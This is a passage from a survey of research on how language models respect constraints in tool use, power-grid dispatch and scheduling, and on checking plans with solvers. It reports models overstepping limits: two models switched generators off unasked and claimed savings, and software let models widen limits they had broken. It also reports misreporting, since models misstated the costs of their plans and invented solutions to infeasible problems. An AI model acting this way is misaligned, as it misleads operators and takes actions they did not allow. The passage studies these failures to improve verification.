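GPT-5.2 solved 18.2 percent of tasks without any violation, the highest share of any model tested. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14.8 percent, or 34.2 percent if violations it later corrected are not counted. It corrected 65 percent of its violations after feedback, whereas OpenAI's o3 corrected 19 percent. Not counting corrected violations is reasonable for a database search, but not for an action that cannot be undone.

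Models broke resource and response constraints most often. Among the resource constraints, they most commonly exceeded the limit on total tool calls. In their final answers, they tended to summarise what the tools had returned and leave out elements that the task required. They invented tools or omitted required settings less often, but those errors made the call fail.

Most models solved more tasks without violations when they reasoned before acting, which Ye and colleagues call thinking mode. Seed-2.0-Pro's rate rose from 10.0 to 14.8 percent, but Kimi K2.5's fell from 10.7 to 7.7 percent. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 broke limits on particular tools less often but exceeded the total limit more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that it planned its use of the restricted tools more carefully but also explored more.

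Reasoning could also lead a model to disregard a correction. The checker's correction to Seed-2.0-Pro was to call a search tool together with one of two permitted tools. Without reasoning, the model did so. With reasoning, its first call paired the search tool with a tool that was not permitted. After the error message, it argued that it had already used one of the permitted tools and called the search tool alone, which broke the same rule.

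### Training that rewards only the result

Ye and colleagues suggest that models make excess tool calls because training rewards them for eventually finishing a task by trial and error, so they learn to overlook limits on the number of attempts. Their experiment cannot test this explanation because it compares already trained models whose training differed in many ways.

Two other papers make part of this explanation plausible. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards only for correct final answers raised its number of tool-call turns from 2.2 to 6.8. This increase doesn't show that the model disregarded a stated limit. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. The model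 stayed within both budgets, but their size hardly affected how much it searched.

The most direct test comes from Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained two small Qwen3.5 models on tasks with a budget of steps, tokens or tool calls, and told the model at every turn how much was left. One version earned a reward $R$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure, whatever it spent. In others, the reward also depended on whether the cost $C$ exceeded the budget $B$:

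$$\tilde{R} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } C \le B \\ -q & \text{if } C > B \end{cases}$$

With $q=0$, a model scores zero whether it exceeds the budget or fails within it, so a model that is about to fail loses nothing by continuing past the budget. With $q=1$, exceeding the budget scores lower than failing within it.

Models trained only on success still complied poorly and used roughly the same amount whatever the stated budget. The better penalties substantially improved both compliance and the number of tasks solved within budget. For example, the models learned to make more tool calls per step when they had few steps. These gains held for budgets not used in training and for a different set of tasks. No method produced perfect compliance. The stricter penalty, $q=1$, generally gave the best compliance, but models trained with it solved fewer tasks within budget on average than those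 trained with $q=0$.

This supports a milder version of the hypothesis. Rewarding success alone does not teach a model to respect a limit, while penalising it for going over budget largely does. It is less clear that rewarding success alone teaches models to ignore limits, because models trained this way did better than untrained ones in Lamb and colleagues' experiments. A reward for repeated tool calls also does not easily explain why models leave required content out of an answer, or why Kruthof's proposals, which involved no tools, did worst on resource limits.

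*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may lead a model to avoid tools even when it needs them. Software can enforce a limit on tool calls without training the model, by refusing any call beyond it, but the task may then remain unfinished.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Newer models also show a gap between knowing a rule and acting on it. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models unusual rules for tasks on a computer or with a simulated robot, such as which items to select or in what order to stack objects. Before acting, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3 percent of multiple-choice questions about the computer rules and 98.0 percent of those about the robot rules. It then succeeded in 57.7 percent of the computer runs and 19.6 percent of the robot runs. The failure rates may overstate how often the model broke a rule it knew, because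 many failures, especially with the robot, may reflect other difficulties with the task, such as moving the arm precisely.

A model can write out a plan to follow a rule and still break the rule. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that had to write two poems totalling at least 300 words. In its reasoning, it planned at least 150 words for each poem, but it then wrote too few.

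Asking a model whether it knows a rule is therefore a poor test of whether it will obey. The question can expose a misunderstanding, but a correct answer shows only that the model can retrieve the rule when asked. Ye and colleagues did not test recall, but their results also suggest that knowing a rule is not enough, since many violations continued even after the checker's feedback identified what was wrong. A developer has to test the output itself. A program can check tool calls at every step, but 130 of the 234 constraints in Kruthof's briefs had no number for a program to test, so someone would have to read the proposal.

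## Dispatching an electric power grid

Grid operators repeatedly decide how much power each generating station should produce. Unlike many constraints in Kruthof's research briefs, almost every constraint on a dispatch plan is an equation or a numerical limit, so a program can check the whole plan. Because conventional solvers can also find good plans, dispatch is a useful task for comparing a language model working alone with one that has a solver.

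### Optimal power flow

A bus is a point on the grid where lines, generators and customers connect. The voltage at a bus has a magnitude $V$ and an angle $\theta$, which measures how far its alternating voltage is ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. Active power, which does useful work, flows along a line mainly because the angles at its two ends differ. Reactive power moves back and forth between pieces of equipment in every cycle and helps maintain the voltage.

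Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing generator outputs and bus voltages that meet demand at the lowest cost. In the standard form, which Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ProOPF*, trace back to 1962, the aim is to minimise

$$\sum_g \left(a_g P_g^2 + b_g P_g + c_g\right)$$

where $P_g$ is the active power from generator $g$ and the other three numbers describe its costs. At every bus $i$, generation minus demand must equal the power that leaves through the lines:

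$$P_i^{\text{gen}}-P_i^{\text{dem}}=\sum_j V_iV_j\left[B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)+G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)\right]$$

Here $\theta_i-\theta_j$ is the difference in angle between buses $i$ and $j$, and $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe the electrical properties of the network between them. A similar equation balances reactive power. Both are equality constraints. The limits are inequality constraints that keep each voltage and each generator's output within a range and prevent any line from carrying more than its rating.

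A sensible guess usually satisfies an inequality, because any value in the range works, but an equality holds only at isolated values once the other quantities are fixed, apart from a small tolerance for rounding. The balance equations are also linked, because each one contains the voltages of the neighbouring buses, so changing a voltage angle to balance one bus can unbalance its neighbours.

### A grid with two buses

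Suppose that a generator at one bus supplies a customer at another through a line without resistance. Engineers often express quantities "per unit", as multiples of a reference value. If the reference is 100 megawatts (MW), a demand of 1.0 per unit is 100 MW. Equipment at both ends keeps the voltage magnitudes at 1.0, and the line's reactance $X$, its opposition to alternating current, is 0.1. The balance equation then reduces to

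$$P=\frac{V_1V_2}{X}\sin\theta=10\sin\theta$$

To deliver 1.0 per unit, the sine must be 0.1, which gives an angle of about 0.100 radians.

Suppose a model gives the generator's output as 1.0, both voltages as 1.0 and the angle as 0.12. These values are within every limit if the voltages may range from 0.95 to 1.05, the generator can produce up to 2.0 and the line can carry 1.5. But at an angle of 0.12, the line would carry 10 sin 0.12, or about 1.2 per unit. That is 20 MW more than the generator produces or the customer uses, so neither bus balances. The balance equations always hold on a real grid, so the state the model gives cannot occur. The actual flows would differ from the planned ones, and on a larger grid some of them might overload a line.

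The error in the angle is only about one degree. Power-flow programs remove such errors by measuring the mismatch and correcting for it, often with the Newton–Raphson method, which divides the mismatch by the rate at which the flow changes with the angle and moves the angle by the result. Starting from 0.12, the first correction reduces the mismatch to about 0.0002 per unit and the second to less than a billionth.

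### Small models without a solver

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to solve optimal power flow directly. The models had either 8 billion or about 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and three were reasoning models. They were given a description of a grid with 14, 30 or 118 buses and a few solved examples, and had to return generator outputs and voltages in a fixed format.

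A program then checked whether the mismatch at each bus was within a tolerance and whether each voltage and each generator's active power were within their ranges. The score was a per-constraint rate, the share of all these checks that the answers passed.

Nearly all scores fell between 55 and 60 percent, whatever the model's size or type. Bernier and colleagues take this plateau as a sign that the models match patterns instead of optimising. Counting the checks gives a more specific explanation. A grid with $N$ buses and $G$ generators has $N$ balance checks, $N$ voltage checks and $G$ generator checks. An answer that respects every limit but balances no bus therefore scores

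$$\frac{N+G}{2N+G}$$

The wrong answer for the two-bus grid passes three of the five checks. *GridMind* (2025), which describes an early agent that calls a power-flow solver, lists the number of generators in each test grid.

| Buses | Generators | Checks | Score with all limits met and no bus balanced | Score of fine-tuned Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 33 | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| 30 | 6 | 66 | 54.5% | 56.5% |
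| 118 | 54 | 290 | 59.3% | 57.2% |

The detailed results fit this explanation. On the 14-bus grid, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B met every voltage and generator limit but balanced only 1.9 percent of the buses, which gives the 58.4 percent in the table. On the 118-bus grid, it scored lower than it would have by meeting every limit and balancing no buses, so it must have broken some limits.

The plateau also hides differences between the models. Before any extra training, two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 balanced between 4 and 12 percent of buses on the two smaller grids. The other four models balanced less than 3 percent, including QwQ, a reasoning model four times as large. Reasoning may have helped the small models, but they still failed to balance most buses.

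### Training on solved problems

Bernier and colleagues trained the three non-reasoning models to imitate correct solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The models then wrote more answers in the right format, and their numbers were closer to the solver's, but they satisfied the balance equations hardly more often than before. The share of buses that Qwen3-8B balanced rose from 0.2 to 4.2 percent on the 30-bus grid and fell from 2.8 to 1.9 percent on the 14-bus grid.

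The two-bus example shows that an answer can be close to the solver's and still be infeasible. The squared error in the angle is only 0.0004, yet neither bus balances. Imitation trains a model to write numbers that look like the solver's, but whether a bus balances can depend on the last digits.

Some fine-tuned models balanced more buses when the prompt contained no solved examples. Without examples, Qwen2.5-32B scored 64.7 percent on the 14-bus grid, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.8 percent on that grid and 61.9 percent on the 30-bus grid. These scores mean that the models balanced at least a seventh of the buses in each case. But their numbers were further from the solver's on average than with examples, and 21 percent of Qwen2.5-32B's answers on the 14-bus grid were unreadable.

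The reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning instead. The training software sampled several answers to each problem and reinforced those with above-average rewards. A readable answer received a reward of 0.5, plus up to 1 more depending on the share of checks it passed.

This had its clearest effect on the 30-bus grid, where the DeepSeek model based on Llama went from balancing 10.6 to 24.6 percent of buses and its overall score rose from about 59 to 65.5 percent. With a line disconnected, which had not happened in training, it still balanced 17.8 percent of buses. On the 14-bus grid, however, the same model dropped from 3.9 to 1.4 percent, and the other DeepSeek model changed little on either grid. The reward for each bus was all or nothing, so halving a large mismatch did not increase it. The models may therefore have had little guidance while their answers were far off.

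The reported scores overstate how well the models performed. Bernier and colleagues scored only readable answers, and on the 118-bus grid even the best fine-tuned model produced one just 38 percent of the time. They did not check line ratings or limits on reactive power, and they do not state how close to balance a bus had to be to count as balanced. They also do not report the share of plans that met every constraint. That share was probably close to zero, because a single unbalanced bus makes a plan infeasible and three quarters of the buses were out of balance after the most successful training.

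### Larger models without a solver

We can infer little from these small, older models about what the leading ones can do. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, gave three much stronger models an easier task, power flow, in which a model receives the generator outputs and has to find only the resulting voltages and flows. They varied the demands and generator settings at random so that the models could not just recall published solutions. The table shows the average imbalance per bus, in MW, based on the flows each model reported.

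| Buses | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| 57 | 33.7 | 44.4 | 38.6 |
| 118 | 60.7 | 83.1 | 95.2 |

Like the small models, GPT-5.5 gave plausible voltages but physically impossible flows. On the 118-bus grid, its voltage magnitudes were off by an average of only 0.007 per unit, but its flows left an average of 83 MW unaccounted for at each bus. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver that accepts a solution only if every power mismatch is below a hundred-millionth of a megavolt-ampere, the unit for active and reactive power combined. If that fails, the solver tries again with a tolerance of a millionth.

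Some slightly older models often failed even on a three-bus grid. Chen, Huang and Sun (2026), in *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, had them carry out a textbook method step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, coming within 5 percent of the correct answer in 54 percent of cases and within 1 percent in only 10 percent. When the prompt set out a numbered procedure and asked for every intermediate result, Gemini came within 5 percent in only 16 percent of cases.

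Models are also poor substitutes for a program that checks operating limits. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on identifying which limits a given operating state violated, which often required calculating the voltages and flows first. GPT-5.4 answered 62.5 percent of these questions correctly, and the next best model, GPT-5.1, answered 32.5 percent. The percentages are imprecise because there were only 40 questions, but the gap between the two models is large.

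*GENCO* (2026) describes a neural network, built specifically for grid calculations, that shares this weakness with language models. Its average imbalance is under 1 percent of the average power, but its worst errors are several times the average power, so a low average error does not guarantee that a particular plan is feasible.

### Models that call a solver

When Rojas and colleagues let the same three models use pandapower, an open-source power-flow program, the average imbalance fell below a millionth of a megawatt on every grid. The models only had to load the grid, run the program and report the result. Rojas and colleagues propose making this approach a general rule: a system should report a number only if a trusted program computed it and it passed an explicit check, and should otherwise report that it failed.

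Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi (2026), in *VeraGrid-Agent*, found a similar improvement on multiple-choice questions about an eight-bus grid. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered 41 to 49 percent correctly without a solver and 97 to 100 percent with one. Only 8 of the 1,050 answers were wrong when the solver was available. In one case, the model never ran the solver. In the other seven, the solver worked but the model misused its results, for example by calculating a line's losses from the flow at only one end.

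How much a program helps a language model depends on how much of the work it takes over. Chowdhury and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to place one to three small generators on a local network to reduce losses and keep voltages steady. The model proposed up to ten placements, and the program calculated the consequences of each but did not search for the best one.

| Method | Best placement found |
|---|---|
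| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% |
| Random proposals, checked by the program | 23% |
| GPT-5.4, one round of ten proposals | 42.5% |
| Simple rule of thumb, checked by the program | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, five rounds of two proposals | 70% |

Feedback helped because the model could use earlier results to choose its next proposals. But five rounds typically took more than seven minutes, while the rule of thumb took a fraction of a second. The largest problem had only 2,278 possible placements, and Chowdhury and colleagues found the correct answers with a conventional program that tried them all. Such a program is the better choice for problems of this size.

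### What the model can still get wrong

Shen and colleagues tested whether language models could turn an engineer's request into working solver code. They counted the code as correct if running it gave the right minimum cost. When the request stated each change in numbers, such as a 10 percent increase in demand at bus 7, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were right 94 percent of the time with examples in the prompt. When the request also required a new kind of constraint or objective, the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was right 38 percent of the time.

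Requests that left the engineering implication unstated were much harder. For instance, a heatwave can make power lines sag, so the code should lower the limit on the power they carry. No off-the-shelf model solved more than 7 percent of these problems, and none solved any that also required a change to the formulation. Giving GPT-5.2 reference code and guidance on interpreting such descriptions raised its success to about 27 percent on both kinds. These models are no longer the strongest, but this type of error matters because the solver may return a feasible, optimal answer to the wrong problem, which is hard to notice.

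A model can also formulate the problem correctly and then take a step the user did not allow. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) asked four models to reduce costs on a 200-bus grid by adjusting generator outputs. The existing plan was already economical, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead switched generators off and reported savings of 37 and 35 percent.

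Removing the command that switches generators off could have prevented this. The software also let models change voltage limits and line ratings, and then checked the result against the changed limits. In principle, a model could therefore clear a violation by widening the limit it had broken. Models should not be able to change the limits that define feasibility unless doing so is part of the task.

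A model can also calculate correctly but reach an unsafe conclusion because it stops searching too soon. In another test on the same grid, the models had to find the single line failures that would cause the most trouble. Three of them found that losing the line between buses 29 and 30 left no feasible dispatch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed this failure and stopped after 7 of its 20 allowed rounds. A program that tested every line would have found it. When there are too many combinations of failures to test, the agent has to choose which to examine. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) therefore penalises agents that call a dangerous case safe, and separately measures how many of the dangers they report are supported by solver results.

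Repairing a faulty grid is harder than reporting a solver's output, because the model must decide what to change. An agent that Rojas and colleagues built on GPT-4o, a much older model, fully repaired 17 of 39 faulty or stressed cases. It repaired 62 percent of cases on the 14-bus grid and 23 percent on the 57-bus grid. The program recalculated the grid after each attempt, so an incomplete repair could not count as a success.

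Mansutti and colleagues gave newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, grids for which the solver could not find a solution. Each grid could be repaired with at most ten small adjustments to generator voltages, transformers or other equipment. Models that could test adjustments in a simulator generally did better than those that had to choose the whole sequence in advance. Dividing the work among several agents cost more without consistently improving the results. Some runs failed because the model proposed a forbidden adjustment, ran out of time or gave its answer in the wrong format.

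Mansutti and colleagues measured voltage quality separately, so a repair could count as successful in their test even if some voltages remained outside the normal range. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) used a program to recalculate agents' answers to 41 types of engineering task. It ignored their written explanations, since a persuasive explanation can accompany a plan that exceeds a generator's limits. Because a checker can also contain mistakes, Trashchenkov treated any task that every agent failed as a possible fault in the task or the checker, and found a bug in one checker this way.

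## Schedules, routes and budgets

Hospitals draw up staff rosters, delivery firms plan routes, and retailers decide which warehouses to open. These plans combine many either-or choices with limits on time, capacity and money, though they don't have to obey physical balance equations as a power grid does. Mature solvers such as Gurobi, a widely used commercial product, can often find the best plan and prove that no better one exists. Researchers can therefore measure both whether a language model's plan is feasible and how far it falls short of the best.

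### Two hundred planning tasks

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 planning tasks, twenty in each of ten areas. A language model wrote the scenarios, and the optimization solver Gurobi confirmed that each had a feasible plan and computed the best one. The models, which included GPT-5.2-pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, could reason before answering but had no tools and only one attempt per task. A checker tested every constraint and recalculated the cost or profit from the model's decisions. An answer counted as optimal if it was feasible and within 0.1 percent of Gurobi's result.

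GPT-5.2-pro had the highest share of feasible answers, 65.0 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro the lowest, 44.5 percent. Feasible answers averaged 89 to 96 percent of the best value, depending on the model, but no model gave answers that were both feasible and optimal on more than 30.5 percent of the tasks. Tso and colleagues conclude that satisfying the constraints is harder for the models than finding a good plan among those that satisfy them. They also note that getting within 5 or 10 percent of the best value is often easy once a plan is feasible, so the high averages are not strong evidence of skill at optimising.

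### A cheap plan with one broken rule

In a small warehouse problem, three shops need 60, 50 and 30 units a week, and a retailer can rent any of three warehouses.

| Warehouse | Capacity (units) | Weekly rent | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | $400 | $2 |
| South | 100 | $500 | $4 |
| East | 100 | $480 | $3 |

Each shop must get its whole order from one warehouse. Total rent may not exceed $1,000, and a union agreement forbids opening both North and East. The shops need 140 units in total, so one warehouse is not enough, and three would exceed the rent limit.

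Opening North and East would cost less than any feasible plan, but it violates one of the eight constraints, so the retailer can't use it. North would supply the shops that need 60 and 30 units and East would supply the other, for a total of 400 + 480 + 90 × 2 + 50 × 3 = $1,210. The constraints are one for each shop, one for each warehouse's capacity, the rent limit and the union agreement. The best feasible plan opens North and South and costs $1,280. Opening South and East is also feasible but costs $1,450, or 13 percent more.

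This is the type of problem that operations researchers call facility location. The tasks in ConstraintBench have more sites and customers, but similar rules.

### Results by type of task

The next table shows results averaged across the six models. The last column shows how far the median feasible answer fell short of the best value.

| Type of task | Feasible | Feasible and optimal | Median shortfall |
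|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0.0% | 9.41% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% | 10.8% | 1.16% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 34.2% | 1.32% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Investment portfolio | 66.7% | 10.0% | 1.11% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0.0% | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 14.2% | 0.00% |
| Project planning | 8.3% | 2.5% | 4.35% |
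| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0.0% | 7.04% |

Crew assignment requires dividing workers' hours among tasks so that every task gets enough hours from qualified workers and the workloads stay balanced. Each rule is easy to satisfy alone, but changes that satisfy one tend to violate another. Only one of the 120 answers was feasible. In production mix, where a factory chooses how much of each product to make, the constraints interact much less.

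When models broke a rule in facility location problems, they usually opened slightly too many sites and exceeded the budget. In vehicle routing, the most common fault was a delivery outside the customer's time window.

The models also misstated the value of their own plans in 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. GPT-5.2-pro once gave a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true cost. Some of the largest discrepancies were only unit errors, such as a percentage in place of a decimal, but software that accepts or rejects plans based on the model's reported value would still make mistakes.

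### Errors that may come from the test

Project planning produced 1,412 of the benchmark's 4,314 violations, and most of them were "duration too short" errors. This error occurred with every model and on nearly every task. Tso and colleagues interpret this as a systematic misunderstanding of durations; the misunderstanding may be about how to count.

Suppose a task starts in week 1 and takes three weeks. A person who counts whole weeks would say it finishes in week 3, because it occupies weeks 1, 2 and 3. A checker that subtracts the start from the finish gets 3 − 1 = 2 and rejects the task as too short; the finish it accepts is week 4. A model that counts whole weeks would fail this check on every task in the project, even if it had planned the order of work well.

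The job-shop results make this explanation more likely. Those tasks also have fixed durations, but the model gives only each operation's start time, so it can't choose the wrong convention for the finish. The same six models produced feasible schedules 76.7 percent of the time on those tasks. Tso and colleagues print only the facility-location prompt, so the project-planning prompts may define the finish clearly, which would count against this explanation. Leaving out project planning raises GPT-5.2-pro's overall feasibility from 65.0 to 71.7 percent.

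Bin packing may have a similar problem. Most of its 691 violations were references to nonexistent bins, such as "b2-1". Tso and colleagues call these hallucinations, but "b2-1" would also be a natural name for the first bin of type b2.

The lack of optimal answers in facility location is also suspicious. GPT-5.2-pro found the optimum in 90 percent of production-mix tasks and 70 percent of job-shop tasks, but its facility-location answers were always feasible and never optimal. Across all six models, the closest of 102 feasible answers was still 0.80 percent from the reference value. Tso and colleagues suggest that the models relied on rules of thumb, such as opening cheap sites and assigning customers to the nearest one. In the paper's cost formula, distance limits which sites may serve a customer but does not affect the cost, so choosing the nearest site could easily waste money.

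The paper's sample prompt requires exactly one open centre to serve each customer, but its printed formula for Gurobi lets several centres share a customer's demand. In the warehouse example, sharing would let North use its last ten units of capacity for part of the 50-unit order, which lowers the cost from $1,280 to $1,260. If $1,260 were the reference value, the best plan the prompt allows would be 1.6 percent too expensive and would not count as optimal.

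Sharing saves money only when a warehouse runs out of capacity, so it would explain all twenty zeros only if that happened in every task. Its effect also seems too small to produce a median shortfall of 9 percent. Rules of thumb probably account for most of the shortfall, though the mismatch may have made the exact optimum unreachable in some tasks. Solving the twenty tasks again without sharing would show whether this is right.

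The benchmark has other limits. Each area has twenty tasks, so one more success raises a model's score in that area by five percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to return a readable answer 13 times, probably because its reasoning used up the space for output, and the benchmark counted each failure as infeasible. The researchers work for a company, Haladir, and propose using their task generator to train models, so they have some interest in the tasks looking hard.

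### Newer models without a solver

Models still produce many infeasible schedules in more recent tests. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) translated 1,132 standard scheduling problems into English and gave them to thirteen models without tools. GPT-5.5 produced a feasible schedule for 55.9 percent of the problems. The next best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 29.5 percent, and nine models stayed below 15 percent. The models ran with their default settings, which may have limited how much some of them could reason.

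GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 98 percent of the job-shop problems but for only 22 percent of the projects in which activities share limited resources and each activity can be done in only one way. Both types have an easy feasible solution, which is to do everything one step at a time in a permitted order. But the prompts asked for a short schedule, and the model probably failed on projects by overlapping activities that cannot run together. Reordering the constraints in the prompt also changed how many the models violated, by more than random variation would explain. A solver would find an equally good schedule whichever order the constraints were in.

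*MathConstraint* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 66.9 percent of 329 other combinatorial problems without tools. On an easier set, the leading models solved 73 to 88 percent of the problems without tools and almost all of the problems with tools.

A model can also offer a solution to a problem that has none. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) reports that a model invented solutions to 3 of 14 infeasible problems when it answered directly. A version that translated each problem for a solver invented none. A version that reasoned step by step without a solver was also almost always right on these problems, which were small.

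### Translating a problem for a solver

When a solver does the search, the model only has to state the problem as equations and code. For the warehouses, it first has to define the decisions. Let $y_w$ be 1 if warehouse $w$ opens and 0 otherwise, and let $x_{iw}$ be 1 if warehouse $w$ supplies shop $i$ and 0 otherwise. The load on a warehouse is then

$$q_w = 60x_{1w}+50x_{2w}+30x_{3w}$$

Next, the model writes down the cost to minimise,

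$$400y_N+500y_S+480y_E+2q_N+4q_S+3q_E$$

and the constraints:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_{iN}+x_{iS}+x_{iE}&=1 &&\text{for each shop } i\\
q_w&\le 100\,y_w &&\text{for each warehouse } w\\
400y_N+500y_S+480y_E&\le 1000\\
y_N+y_E&\le 1
\end{aligned}$$

The second line also prevents a closed warehouse from supplying anything, because its capacity becomes zero. The model then writes code that passes the problem to the solver. The solver returns North and South at $1,280, with a proof that no plan allowed by the equations is cheaper. If the code crashes or the solver finds no feasible plan, the surrounding software can send the resulting message back to the model for another attempt.

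OptiMUS, a 2024 system built on GPT-4, divided these steps among several copies of the model. One wrote the equations, one wrote the code, and one evaluated the result. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that OptiMUS beat ordinary prompting by more than 40 percentage points on one set of problems.

A language model can state a problem for a solver or write its own search program. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 4,577 instances of 100 combinatorial problems. GPT-5.3-Codex got 70.2 percent right when it stated the problem for a solver through a Python library, and 63.4 percent when it programmed the search itself. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 71.6 and 60.6 percent. A checker rejected 14 to 19 percent of the answers returned by the models' own search programs, compared with 11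 to 12 percent of those returned by the solver programs.

Asking models for faster code brought median speed-ups of only 3 to 12 percent and caused serious errors on some problems. Models replaced a complete search with an approximate one, or added unverified limits that excluded the right answer. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that the model only state the problem, and that developers separately check any shortcut it adds.

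### How often the translation is right

Researchers usually test translation by running the model's program and comparing the resulting cost or profit with a reference value. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the following first-attempt success rates.

| Model | NL4Opt | IndustryOR | OptMATH | MIPLIB-NL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 67.0% | 40.4% | 29.1% |
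| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.2% | 64.0% | 60.2% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 67.0% | 51.8% | 40.9% |
| SIRL (32 billion parameters) | 98.0% | 42.0% | 45.8% | 1.4% |

NL4Opt consists of short textbook problems. IndustryOR and OptMATH are harder, and MIPLIB-NL has industrial problems with thousands of numbers in separate data files. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) describes SIRL, a specialised model trained with rewards determined by the solver's results. SIRL beats the general models on textbook problems but solves almost none of the industrial ones.

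An average across benchmarks depends on how many easy problems it includes. *PEARL* (2026) retested a smaller version of SIRL on eight benchmarks. The model solved 82 percent of all the problems, but its average score was 67 percent when each benchmark counted equally.

Many of the reference answers are wrong. For *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had specialists review three benchmarks. The specialists found that 50 percent of the problems in IndustryOR and 41 percent of those in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. Some lacked necessary data, and others had incorrect answers or no feasible solution. On the corrected versions, the older GPT-5 scored 82.7 percent on IndustryOR and 81.8 percent on the linear problems in OptMATH, well above GPT-5.5's scores in the table. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the selection of problems differed, but the low scores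 on these two benchmarks understate what the models can do.

OptiMind has 20 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. Its developers collected roughly 200 hints about common mistakes and trained the model to revise its program after seeing the solver's output. With hints and five rounds, it scored 78.5 percent on the corrected IndustryOR and 91.0 percent on the corrected OptMATH. GPT-5 scored 83.2 and 89.9 percent with five rounds and no hints.

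The software around the model also affects the result. *ORPilot* (2026) reached 46 percent on the original IndustryOR benchmark with GPT-4o, while a later version of OptiMUS had reached 37 percent with the same model.

### The right answer to the wrong problem

Suppose the model leaves out the last line of the warehouse equations, the union agreement. The solver then returns North and East at $1,210 and correctly reports that this plan is optimal for the equations it received. The retailer may well be pleased with the plan, because it costs $70 less than the true optimum.

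In *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues had eleven models write solver programs for 561 tasks. Gurobi returned a solution labelled optimal for 4,602 of the 6,171 programs, but 338 of these solutions, about 7 percent, had the wrong value. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 91.3 percent of all tasks right. Correct programs needed 1.5 to 2 times as much solver time overall as programs based on expert formulations, and one by GPT-5.5 needed 236 times as much.

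The mistakes can be subtle. In one OptiMind problem, some regions have too much medicine and others too little. A model excluded shipments between surplus regions, reasoning that they would add cost and never help. But going through a second surplus region can be cheaper, for example when a direct shipment costs $10 per unit and the two shorter legs cost $3 and $4. Because the equations did not allow the detour, the solver could not select that route. Other common mistakes are swapping inflow and outflow, and requiring whole numbers where fractions are acceptable.

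Error messages are little help with faults like these. Peran and colleagues cite an estimate that only 21 to 31 percent of failures are coding errors, which such messages can reveal. The solver's plan sometimes reveals the mistake. In one OptiMind example, the plan stored more goods than the warehouse could hold. The model detected this and reversed an inequality it had written backwards.

A correct value does not prove that the equations are correct either. If the model omits the $1,000 rent limit instead of the union agreement, the solver still returns North and South at $1,280, and a benchmark would mark the program as correct. The fault appears only when the data change. If South's rent rises to $620, a correct program reports that no plan fits the limit, while the faulty one still returns North and South, with a total rent of $1,020. It is unclear how common such faults are. Specialists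 examined 30 OptiMind programs with correct values and found no errors, but a sample of that size could easily miss a fault that affects a few percent of programs.

### Checking the equations

A method called ReLoop tests for missing constraints by changing a number in the problem and running the program again. If the rent limit falls to $800, the warehouse problem has no solution, so a program that still returns $1,280 must be missing the limit. The change has to be large enough, since lowering the limit to $950 would not affect a correct program's answer.

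Peran and colleagues report that ReLoop raised the share of correct programs from 22.6 to 31.1 percent for a version of Claude Opus on retail problems with many interacting constraints. On the same problems, the solver found a solution for 91.1 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs, but only 0.5 percent stated the problem correctly.

*ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's written equations with its code. A logic solver searches for a plan that one permits and the other forbids. If the equations contain the union agreement and the code does not, the solver can return North and East as a counterexample and identify the missing line. If it finds no such plan, this proves that both allow the same plans. The method covers linear problems and also checks whether the equations and code rank the plans in the same order.

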